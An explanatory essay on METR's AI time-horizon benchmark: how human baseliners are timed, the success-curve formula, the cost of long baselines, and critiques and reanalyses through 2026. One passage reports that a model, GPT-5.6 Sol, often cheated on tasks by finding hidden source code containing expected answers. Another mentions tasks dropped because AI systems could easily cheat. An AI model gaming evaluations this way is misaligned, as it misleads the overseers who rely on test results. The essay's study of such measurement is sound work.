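The experts worked for a median of 67 hours and none reached the 120-hour limit, so they still had time to think when their computing budget ran out. An average expert attempt cost $9,123, including salary, compared with $282 for Opus 5.5. Jaffe and Sherburn also plotted results against cost on four of the tasks. Opus 5.5 did better than the experts for less money throughout, so the curves never crossed and Opus 5.5 had no expenditure horizon on those tasks.

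### An expert with no time limit

A measured curve gives a minimum for what an expert with unlimited time would achieve, because more hours can't make the result worse if the expert keeps the best solution so far. It is harder to estimate how much the result would eventually improve beyond the last measured point.

RE-Bench's human curve can't settle that. It seems to flatten towards the end, and the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, suggested that people were getting close to the best possible scores. But METR's method would flatten the curve in any case, because the best of several eight-hour attempts can't exceed the best eight-hour attempt.

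The NanoGPT records are better evidence about long periods of work, since each contributor built on what earlier ones had found. METR estimates that the work needed for a 1% speed-up stayed about the same while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. Halving the time takes about 69 successive cuts of 1%, which at 16 hours each is about 1,100 hours, or just over half a person-year. Dozens of people shared that work, though, and one person might have run out of ideas much earlier. METR also doubts that this would hold over a wider range of training times. It can't hold indefinitely, because an expert with unlimited time could then bring the training time as close to zero as they liked.

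In TasteVal, the experts used up their computing budget before they ran out of hours, so more hours alone might have changed little. Jaffe and Sherburn found no clear evidence that a larger computing budget would have put the experts ahead of the models. But the experts' results varied widely, and nobody has tested them with a larger budget.

The idealized-human baseline is also harder to define for open-ended tasks, because it isn't clear how much time they need. An expert looking for a particular bug is done once they find it, but a program can always be made faster. A practical place to stop on the cost curve is where the next improvement costs more than it is worth. A company that spends $1 million a year on training would save about $10,000 a year from a 1% speed-up, so it should keep paying an expert who can deliver one for $2,500. A hobbyist with a single GPU should stop much earlier.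 The standard for an AI system would then depend on who needs the program and how much they use it.

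## METR's time horizon: a scale built from timed experts

Most of the tasks in METR's time-horizon tests don't have this difficulty because it is clear when a person has completed them. METR can therefore order these tasks by how long they take a person and find the length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. That length is the system's 50% time horizon.

The scale in Kwa, West and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of METR's time-horizon paper, has 170 tasks. Sixty-six of them, known as SWAA (software atomic actions), take a person 1 to 30 seconds. Another 97 come from HCAST, a METR collection of software tasks that range from one minute to about 30 hours, and the other seven are the RE-Bench tasks. These examples show the range:

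| Task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Choose which of four files is a shell script | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a script that converts data between formats, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Rewrite a tool for testing trading strategies to run up to 30 times faster | 8 hours |

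METR has since enlarged the collection to 228 tasks.

### Timing the baseliners

To time its tasks, METR looks for people who might plausibly do them in their job. In AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, who also led the work on GPQA, explains that a person picked at random would not normally do this kind of work, so their time would mean little. METR's baseliners are low-context workers with about five years' relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

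On HCAST tasks, baseliners work in the same software environment as the AI agents, and METR records their screens and voices to prevent cheating. They are not allowed to use AI tools, although RE-Bench's baseliners were. They earn bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks. They used a web page that stopped the clock as soon as they chose an answer, because METR's usual timing method can be off by several seconds.

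Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts by people, which took 2,529 hours in total. Of these attempts, 249 were on SWAA tasks, which take only seconds, so nearly all the hours went on HCAST and RE-Bench. People succeeded 286 times on these longer tasks, but the paper gives the number of attempts as 558 in one place and 454 in another, so the success rate was either 51% or 63%. The paper used only part of HCAST. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* reports 563 attempts by 140 people for the whole of it.

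METR then discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It uses this mean because completion times are roughly log-normal, so a person is about as likely to take more than twice the typical time as less than half of it. One very slow person could dominate an ordinary average.

A single attempt is only a rough guide to a task's length. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of the true value, so a one-hour task might take one baseliner 20 minutes and another three hours. Averaging four attempts narrows the factor to about 1.7. Researchers estimated the length of tasks that nobody had completed under timed conditions, including 21 of the 97 HCAST tasks.

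Kwa and colleagues use a different rule for RE-Bench because its tasks have no natural end. Its baseliners had eight hours, so they count each task as eight hours long. An AI system passes if it reaches the average score of the people who worked for seven to nine hours.

### From task lengths to a horizon

Each AI system attempts every task several times, originally about eight and now six. METR then fits a success curve to the results:

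p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the system's 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half, whatever β is. METR chooses the h and β that make the system's record of successes and failures most likely. It also gives less weight to closely related tasks. Each task in a family of n counts for 1/√n, so nine versions of a crossword task together count as three tasks.

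To find the horizon for any other success rate, solve the formula for t:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose that h is 8 hours and β is 1. For an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is 1.25 − 1 = 0.25, so the 80% horizon is 8 × 0.25 = 2 hours. Two systems with the same 50% horizon can have very different 80% horizons if their curves differ in steepness:

| β | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on a one-hour task |
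|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 hours | 30 minutes | 74% |
| 1 | 8 hours | 2 hours | 89% |
| 2 | 8 hours | 4 hours | 98% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which corresponds to a β of about 1.

A 50% horizon averages over tasks that the system can do and tasks that it can't, so the system doesn't have an even chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

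Because METR fits a single curve to all the tasks, results on very easy ones can affect a horizon of many hours. METR showed this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved its record but lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. Its real failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow, and a shallow curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves would cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

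METR also has few tasks at some lengths. According to *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous shash42, only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range that contained the best models' horizons in 2025. METR's margins of error reflect this shortage. METR reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

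### How conventions change the number

The formula depends only on the ratio t/h, so if every task became 25% longer, every horizon would also become 25% longer. A convention that changes all task lengths by the same factor therefore changes each system's horizon but not the time horizons take to double.

The choice of average is a convention of this kind. In the earlier example of three baseliners, the two who succeeded took 2 hours and 8 hours. The geometric mean of their times is 4 hours, and the arithmetic mean is 5 hours, or 25% more. METR estimates that using the arithmetic mean on its real data would also raise the averages by about 25%.

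The baseliners' skill matters in the same way. If METR replaced them with engineers who needed half the time for everything, an eight-hour horizon would become a four-hour horizon without any change in the AI system.

Knowledge of the project can make a much larger difference. Kwa and colleagues took several real problems from one of METR's code repositories and timed the people who maintained it and outside contractors. The maintainers fixed three problems in five minutes each, while contractors took between 69 and 93 minutes. A fourth problem took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's solution still needed changes before METR could use it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If contractors take 16 times as long, an eight-hour horizon on their scale corresponds to half an hour of a maintainer's time.

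The AI systems' results on these problems fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. One problem was to write simple comments in ten files, which took a maintainer less than five minutes. Three models from 2024 failed at it in about 30 attempts. It should have been easy for them judging by the maintainer's time, but a contractor had needed over an hour and a half. Kwa and colleagues concluded that horizons may correspond better to the work of people with little context. It is unsurprising that contractors were slower than maintainers, but the size of the gap is very uncertain because there were only four pairs of times.

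These differences matter less for METR's forecasts than for a particular model's horizon. If every horizon were half as long, the trend would reach any given length one doubling time later, which is about seven months on the original trend.

The effect of leaving out failed attempts is more complicated because it varies by task. Fewer than half of the baseliners succeeded at many of the longer tasks, so METR discards more information about those than about the short ones. Kwa and colleagues think that, as a result, they may have underestimated both the lengths of the longer tasks and the pace of AI progress.

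Random errors probably have the opposite effect at the top of the scale, since the tasks that appear longest are often ones whose baseliners happened to be slow. METR's rough correction for this lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, but METR was very unsure of the size of the effect and could not rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

Dropping the failures also means that a short task may be one that hardly anyone can do. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, compared multiplying two-digit numbers by hand with solving a simple differential equation. Each takes a few minutes for people who can do it, so the two tasks have about the same length, even though far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replied that METR wants to factor out expertise, because other benchmarks already measure it, and get closer to something like the number of actions a task requires. This fits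 the rule GPQA suggests, that an idealized expert should have the necessary training before the clock starts.

### A horizon for people

METR's formula can also produce a horizon for people. Kwa and colleagues fitted a success curve to the baseliners' attempts and got a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours. They had expected about eight hours, because METR paid people for up to eight hours on each task. With that limit, even among capable people, about half should fail a task that typically takes eight hours, because they would need more time.

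By this measure, GPT-5 was already ahead of the baseliners in 2025. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, another LessWrong post, argues that METR should compare AI systems with the human success curve instead of a fixed 50% success rate. It defines a system's horizon as the task length at which the two curves cross, where the system is more reliable than people on shorter tasks and less reliable on longer ones. In METR's formula, the curves cross where (t/h)^β is the same for both.

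GPT-5's 50% horizon was 137 minutes, compared with 98 for the baseliners, but the human curve was shallower. Based on the curves, GPT-5 would succeed on about 66% of one-hour tasks and about 17% of 16-hour tasks, compared with about 57% and 22% for the baseliners. The curves cross at about 4.5 hours, roughly twice GPT-5's 50% horizon. According to the post, horizons on this measure were doubling every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

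The crossing point is very unstable when the two curves have nearly the same slope. For Claude Opus 4.5 it was 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years, which according to the post should not be taken literally. If people had succeeded at 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, Opus 4.5's crossing point would have been 36 minutes.

Kwa and colleagues thought the human horizon of 1.5 hours was artificially low because many baseliners failed for reasons that would not apply to an AI system, such as lacking the right expertise, being interrupted or getting bored. The pay scheme also encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early, since they could often earn more by moving on to another task. The estimate therefore partly reflects how long contractors had a financial reason to keep working.

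The post acknowledges that the human data are weak but still argues for using them instead of a fixed threshold, because nobody knows whether people could succeed at half of much longer and harder tasks. The post is right that a 50% horizon of eight hours doesn't make an AI system equal to a person with eight hours. But these baseliners are a poor substitute for the imagined expert, who has as much time as the task needs and no reason to leave for better-paid work. Extending their curve to month-long tasks gives a success rate of a few percent, which is implausibly low for professional software projects. A useful comparison would need new baselines from people with good reasons to keep going.

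### Witkin's criticism of the sample

Witkin objects more generally to how METR got its human times. METR recruited the HCAST baseliners mainly through its employees' professional networks and got roughly three successful attempts per task. Witkin calls this an extremely small and biased sample that can't support conclusions about software engineers as a whole, and argues that hourly pay rewarded baseliners for working slowly.

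Kwa and colleagues concede much of the first point. They say their estimates are noisy because the samples are small, and may also be skewed. They also think their baseliners are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would mean the task lengths understate how long an average engineer would take.

METR argues that the trend doesn't depend on precise human times. Adding random errors to the times barely changed the result, and METR argues that even errors related to task length would have little effect on the doubling time, because the lengths span a factor of about 10,000. It makes an exception for the longest tasks, most of which have no timed baseline, because a systematic error in their times could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025.

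This is a reasonable defence of the long-run trend, but it doesn't make any single task's length reliable. An idealized-human baseline is about one specified kind of expert, so it requires a good estimate of that expert's time rather than a representative sample of engineers. If 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three, the average of three attempts is still uncertain by a factor of nearly two.

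The objection to hourly pay seems weaker once the bonuses are included. Baseliners earned $50–100 an hour. Witkin reports that they also got a bonus for success, equal to half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on the task, and that the fastest person got a further bonus twice as large. For someone earning $80 an hour on a task that takes four hours on average, the bonuses would be $160 for success and another $320 for being fastest. Stretching the work by two hours would bring in $160 in wages but risk losing the $320, and the person could have earned the same wages on another task. Some people may still have worked slowly, especially if they had no chance of being fastest, but METR's own concern was that people gave up too soon.

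### Does human time track difficulty for AI?

A time horizon is only useful if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI systems. Across all their tasks, Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time explained about 83% of the variation in AI success rates (R² = 0.83). Much of that fit comes from combining tasks of a few seconds with tasks of several hours. A LessWrong commenter, chelsea, gives much lower R² values within each set of tasks: 0.48 for HCAST, 0.27 for SWAA and 0.01 for RE-Bench. The RE-Bench value means little because its tasks are all almost the same length. But within HCAST, about half of the variation must come from something other than human time.

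Part of it comes from what Kwa and colleagues call messiness. They scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features that make real work difficult, such as a novel situation or the need to coordinate in real time. For tasks of the same length, each additional feature lowered the AI success rate by about 8 percentage points. The tasks averaged 3.2 of these features, while Kwa and colleagues think writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

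Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by programming, provides human times from volunteers instead of paid contractors. It records how long after a problem's publication each user submits a correct answer. Slower users may have started later, so Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, take the geometric mean of the five fastest times for each of 50 problems. They compare these means with 3,840 attempts by AI systems.

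Here too, AI systems failed more often on the problems that took people longer. Holmes and Schmitt sorted the problems into six groups by how long they took people and tested whether success fell exponentially, as it would if every additional hour carried the same risk of a fatal mistake. For the typical AI system, an exponential curve explained 92% of the variation in success between groups, though a good fit is easier to get with only six groups than with individual problems. GPT-5.4 had the longest 50% horizon, at 4.3 hours.

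The AI systems' effort also rose with human time, but more slowly. On problems it solved at least half the time, GPT-5.4 generated about 56% more text per correct answer when human time doubled. This may be because people spend much of their time writing and debugging programs, which AI systems do quickly.

The five fastest people on a competitive website are a very different human baseline from METR's contractors, so a Project Euler horizon and a METR horizon of the same length don't represent the same level of ability. If a more ordinary strong solver took three times as long as those five, GPT-5.4's horizon would be about 13 hours instead of 4.3. Holmes and Schmitt consider the human baseline the largest limitation of their study.

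Human time is a weaker guide to how hard a task is for AI when the system has to operate a computer through its screen. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab, has 108 such tasks, such as filing an expense claim with evidence from emails and bank records. The typical task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The paper compares human times with the average scores of five AI models. Of the tasks that take people over two hours, 76.3% were hard for the models. Of those that take less than half an hour, 44.4% were also hard and only 11.1% were easy.

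Some of these tasks are difficult for reasons that have little to do with length. In one, the agent has to close a moving pop-up window. A person does this without thinking, but the agent works from still screenshots, and the window has moved by the time it clicks. The group of easy tasks may be very small, because 11.1% and 44.4% are what one and four tasks out of nine would give. The share of tasks that models completed did fall with length, from 20–24% for two of the leading models on tasks under 45 minutes to zero on those over 163 minutes. But a task that takes a person little time can still be hard for an AI system. When METR applied its own method to visual computer use, it found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks.

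Even on METR's software tasks, the same proportional increase in human time doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, so going from 3 to 30 minutes adds as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption when they reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks, and instead estimated the relationship from the pattern of successes and failures.

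They found that difficulty hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, but that the relationship is close to METR's assumption elsewhere. The step from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for an AI system than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their curves also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's did. Difficulty may rise so little in that range partly because people spend time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, which makes a task longer without making it harder. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baseline attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time this way.

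The correction mainly affects models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and makes little difference to the strongest recent ones. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI system's ability on a scale without units. After rescaling, the estimates almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how AI ability has grown, even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

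METR's tasks stop at about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the relationship keeps the same shape for longer tasks. It could become steeper, or it could flatten again, in which case a jump from a week to a month might represent very little progress.

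## Tasks over eight hours: why METR estimates instead of timing

METR has timed the fewest people on its longest tasks, the range the strongest AI systems have now reached. In January 2026 it released an enlarged version of its time-horizon tests, with 228 tasks. METR listed 31 of the tasks as taking a human eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the other 26.

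The first version of the tests had 14 tasks of that length, six of them with measured baselines. METR has since more than doubled the number of long tasks, but the number with measured baselines fell to five. It needed longer tasks because AI systems had improved so much. METR (2026) explains in its February progress report that the tasks used for the original horizons had mostly taken human contractors eight hours or less.

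### Experts' estimates and test runs

METR gets its estimates from expert judgment or from quality-check runs, in which someone works through a task to make sure it functions properly. METR did not say in its January announcement how many of the 26 estimates came from each source.

An expert's estimate depends on foreseeing where a person would get stuck, which is difficult for a task that nobody has tried. A quality-check run avoids this problem because somebody did the work. But that person may already know the task, making the time too short, or may stop to note faults in it, making the time too long.

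*The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), an article critical of METR's chart, describes one of the long tasks. The person has to write software that matches payments from different time zones and in different currencies, without processing any payment twice. The instructions are 3,000 words long, and there are many unusual cases to handle. METR's data list the human time as 23 hours 37 minutes, or about three working days. The minutes mean very little, because even an average of four timed attempts would leave a likely range of about 14 to 40 hours, given METR's own figures for how much people's times vary.

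For the January version, METR also revised the human times for about one in six of the tasks it kept from the first version. It rewrote the definitions of 40 tasks and removed 15, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring contained errors, or an AI system could easily cheat. Human attempts can reveal some of these faults, so tasks without a measured baseline may be more likely to have undiscovered ones.

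### What it costs to time people

At METR's rates of $50–100 an hour, the 2,529 hours of human attempts in its original paper would have cost between $126,000 and $253,000 before bonuses. A simple model gives the cost of timing people on a single task:

cost = hourly pay × task hours × successful attempts wanted ÷ success rate

Dividing the number of successes wanted by the success rate gives the expected number of attempts. With three successes and a success rate of 50%, which are roughly METR's own figures, it should expect to pay for six attempts. At $100 an hour, an 8-hour task then costs 100 × 8 × 6 = $4,800. The cost rises in proportion to the length of the task, and it rises further if fewer people succeed:

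| Task | One attempt | Three successes at a 50% success rate | Three successes at a 20% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | $800 | $4,800 | $12,000 |
| One month (167 hours) | $16,700 | about $100,000 | about $250,000 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | $200,000 | $1.2 million | $3 million |

Timing a single one-year task would take 12,000 hours of human work at the 50% rate, nearly five times the total for all the human attempts in METR's original paper. A useful test needs many tasks. Thirty one-month tasks would cost about $3 million, and thirty one-year tasks about $36 million.

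The 20% column may be more accurate for long tasks. The success curve that METR fitted to its baseliners predicts that they would complete only about 22% of 16-hour tasks. But many of them gave up because of pay or boredom, so people with a proper contract for a month's work would probably do better.

The model assumes that a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one. If people who fail tend to stop early, the cost is lower. Let w be the hourly pay, t the task's length in hours, n the number of successes wanted and s the success rate. There will be about n(1 − s)/s failures, and if each lasts a fraction f of the task's length, the cost is:

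w × t × n × (1 + f(1 − s)/s)

When f is 1, this is the same as the simple model. If people who fail at the 8-hour task give up after a quarter of the time, the cost falls from $4,800 to $3,000 at a 50% success rate, and from $12,000 to $4,800 at a 20% success rate. This saving depends on people realising early that they are going to fail. Someone working on a month-long project may not discover until the last week that it doesn't work.

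Six is also only the expected number of attempts. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, an organisation that budgeted $1.8 million for a one-year baseline, enough for nine attempts, would still have about a 9% chance of getting fewer than three successes.

Under the scheme that Witkin describes, bonuses raise the total cost of an 8-hour task at $100 an hour from $4,800 in wages to $6,800. Three success bonuses add $1,200, and the bonus for the fastest person adds $800. With bonuses in the same proportion to wages, a one-year task would cost $1.7 million.

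The model leaves out other costs, such as writing and checking the task and finding qualified people who are available. Many skilled engineers would accept a day's paid work at the weekend, but they would have to take leave from their job for a month-long task and quit for a year-long one. Those who agree may want more than $100 an hour, and they may not be typical of the experts the baseline is supposed to represent. Some will also drop out. If one in three people leaves halfway through for reasons unrelated to the task, METR has to start 50% more attempts to get the same number of complete ones, and it still pays for the work done before each person left.

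TasteVal's experiment-planning tests suggest that the model is roughly right for a task of a week or two. The experts worked for a median of 67 hours, which would cost $6,700 at $100 an hour. The average attempt actually cost $9,123, including salary. But the experts did not have to succeed, because TasteVal scored whatever they had achieved when their computing budget ran out.

For tasks only slightly over eight hours, METR's payment rules were a more direct obstacle to timing people than cost. METR generally paid people for up to eight hours on each task, and few people will complete a 16-hour task in that time. If the 26 tasks without measured baselines take 16 hours on average, six attempts at each would need about 2,500 hours of work, roughly as much as METR had already paid for. This would cost about $250,000, which is expensive but possible for an organisation of this kind.

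### Timing people takes too long

Delay is harder to fix with money. METR runs an AI agent six times on each task and says all the runs should in theory take about a day, or one to two weeks including the time to deal with breakdowns and check for cheating. A timed baseline takes at least as long as the task, so even if METR hired six people at once to do a one-year task, it would wait at least a year for the result.

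AI systems would improve a great deal in that year. In the January version of METR's tests, the horizons of the best systems since 2023 doubled every 131 days. At that rate, horizons would grow about sevenfold in a year. A one-year task that was far beyond AI systems when the baseliners started might be within reach by the time they finished.

It also means that timing people on a task at the limit of what AI systems can do becomes about seven times as expensive each year, because the cost of a baseline is proportional to the task's length. If a baseline for such a task costs $4,800 this year, one for its replacement will cost about $33,000 next year and about $230,000 the year after.

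Collecting fewer successes per task saves money. A single success costs a third as much as three, but it leaves the task's length uncertain by a factor of about three instead of nearly two. This can be worthwhile when measuring an AI system's time horizon, because the errors in different tasks' times partly cancel out if they are independent, and the money saved can pay for more tasks. It is a poor way to find out how long one particular job would take an expert.

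Expert estimates are cheaper still, but their errors may not cancel out. If experts generally expect long projects to take twice as long as they do, or half as long, averaging over 26 tasks doesn't reduce that error.

### The 16-hour limit

The shortage of long tasks became a serious problem during 2026, as AI systems began to complete most of the tasks METR had. To locate a 50% horizon, METR needs some tasks that the system usually completes and others that it usually fails. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February, could solve some of METR's hardest problems, so it was difficult to put an upper limit on its abilities. METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein stressed on Twitter that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

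The success curve shows that the long tasks provide little evidence for distinguishing one long horizon from another. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 31 long tasks take 16 hours and that β is 1. A system with a 16-hour horizon should complete about 16 of them (half), while one with a 32-hour horizon should complete about 21 (two thirds). Five more successes would therefore double a system's estimated horizon, and a handful of lucky runs or faulty tasks could produce most of that difference.

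The formula can also give horizons well beyond METR's longest tasks. If a system succeeded at 90% of 30-hour tasks, a curve with β equal to 1 would put its 50% horizon at 270 hours, even if nobody had tested it on tasks longer than 30 hours. Such an estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve and on whether those tasks do take people 30 hours.

METR's other choices also began to affect its estimates more. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported correcting a mistake in how it fitted its curves. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less.

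On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, with a warning: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." The warning is about the AI system's time horizon, and doesn't mean that the human time for every 16-hour task is unreliable. But the two are related, because most of the tasks needed to measure a 16-hour horizon have lengths that METR estimated instead of timing.

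METR's June results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. The model cheated often, for example by finding hidden source code that contained the expected answer. According to Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy*, METR got a horizon of about 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a much larger difference than errors in human times are likely to cause.

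### METR's update of November 2026

METR responded by adding tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original tests, along with more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's tests of public models on skills that could speed up AI research.

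The longer tasks extend the range in which METR can measure AI systems, but estimating the human time is still the only practical way to label most tasks this long. Under the model above, a single one-month task costs about $100,000. MirrorCode, in which AI systems rebuild whole programs, has the same problem with tasks that take weeks or months.

The models did worse where the work required judgment. In one test, METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the results. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. In another test, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

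Even so, the models are getting better at designing evaluations. METR rated the work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Presumably, a design can meet METR's minimum standard and still be one that its researchers would not want to use.

In tasks like these, the human baseline is mostly a standard of quality. An experienced researcher and a careless one might both take two days to design an evaluation, so the time taken doesn't show whether the result is good. METR could measure how long a person takes to produce an evaluation that its staff consider useful, but the result would depend on how strict the staff were. A timed baseline would also cost more, because METR would have to pay experts to judge every attempt.

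The difference between the two kinds of task may come from how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets rewards for good results, works well for coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to use for work such as choosing a research direction, where it may take months to find out whether the choice was right. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

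In the same week, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay about these data, argues that METR-style horizons greatly exaggerate what AI systems can do in practice. It calculates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. It finds that the horizons forecasters predict from Epoch AI's general index of AI capability are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

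Some of that gap probably arises because METR's times are those of low-context workers. The essay accepts an estimate that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times as fast, and METR's own small comparison found that the people who maintained its code were 5 to 18 times as fast as contractors. If the true factor is 10, other causes, such as unclear instructions, would have to explain the remaining differences of about 3.3 and 4.1 times. The essay had already adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, so the unadjusted gap would be larger.

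To close the part of the gap that comes from the choice of human, METR would have to time people who already know the project, rather than more contractors.

### How far uncertain times change the results

A few days after METR's update, ErnestScribbler published a reanalysis that tested how much the uncertainty in human times matters. It accounts for the small number of attempts, the failed attempts, and the tasks that no person completed, and includes the resulting uncertainty in its estimates of the horizons and the doubling time.

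The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Including the uncertainty in human times widened their confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3.

These errors are easier to judge as months of progress. At 131 days per doubling, a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months. Counting the failures corresponds to between one and a half and two and a half months. Either error would therefore move a trend-based forecast of when AI systems will reach a one-month horizon by less than half a year. But the factor of 2.3 would matter a lot to someone who wanted to know whether a particular system could do a 12-hour job, since dividing a 12-hour horizon by 2.3 leaves about five hours.

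Kwa and colleagues were concerned that leaving out failed attempts had made them underestimate the pace of progress. The reanalysis partly addresses this concern, since it suggests that leaving out failures has little effect on the pace, although it affects each horizon considerably.

An earlier reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, treated the human times as known because its author did not have all the raw data. It warned that this made its margins of error too narrow, and that the effect could be large. A widening of 14% is fairly modest by comparison, though the two analyses use different methods. The earlier one found a bigger problem, which is that METR did not allow for how widely tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. It concluded that this made METR's 80% horizons roughly ten times too long, but estimated that the correction would move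 forecasts by no more than about a year. That estimate is plausible, since a factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, or 14 months at 131 days each.

The choice of tasks has changed METR's trend more than any of these corrections to human times. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the first version of the tests and 131 days, about 20% shorter, with the January 2026 version. METR's estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Most of the change came from the different tasks and from random variation between runs, and a smaller part came from new testing software. The set of models was also slightly different. A 20% change is within METR's margin of error, but it is at least twice as large as any change ErnestScribbler found.

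### Errors that grow with the length of the task

The errors that could distort the trend are those that get larger or smaller as tasks get longer.

ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have used stronger baseliners for its harder tasks. This could happen because METR looks for people with suitable experience, and because only the most capable people finish the hardest tasks. If it did happen, METR's lengths for those tasks are too short compared with its lengths for easy ones. The public data can't settle this, so ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

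Suppose the best AI systems progress from one-minute tasks to 17-hour tasks, which is about ten doublings. If the people who did the 17-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did the one-minute tasks, METR would record the long tasks as 8.5 hours and count about nine doublings instead of ten. It would then underestimate the pace of AI progress, because its estimate of the doubling time would be about 11% too long. If the people who did the long tasks were four times as fast, the estimate would be 25% too long.

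Bad estimates for long tasks could have the opposite effect. Suppose that METR has the right times for shorter tasks, where it has watched people work, but that its experts' estimates for long tasks are twice the true length. A model released at the start of the period has a horizon of two hours. Another, released 262 days later, has a true horizon of eight hours, but METR reports 16:

| | True horizon | Reported horizon |
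|---|---|---|
| First model | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Second model, 262 days later | 8 hours | 16 hours |
| Doublings | 2 | 3 |
| Doubling time | 131 days | 87 days |

The second model's horizon is overstated by one doubling, which is equal to about four months of progress at the usual rate. On the chart, AI progress would appear to have suddenly sped up by half. Later models' horizons would be doubled too, so the apparent speed-up would stop once all the new models were in the range of the long tasks. It would continue only if the experts' estimates became steadily worse as tasks got longer.

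If the experts instead estimated half the true length, the second model's reported horizon would be four hours, and the chart would show a slowdown even though progress was steady.

This kind of error probably had little effect on the trend up to 2025. In the January version of the tests, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, at about five hours and 20 minutes, so the best models' horizons were still in the range where METR had timed more people. The estimated tasks had some influence, because METR fits one curve to all the results. They matter far more for models released in 2026, because the difference between a six-hour and a 12-hour horizon depends largely on tasks of about those lengths or longer, and METR had measured baselines for very few of those.

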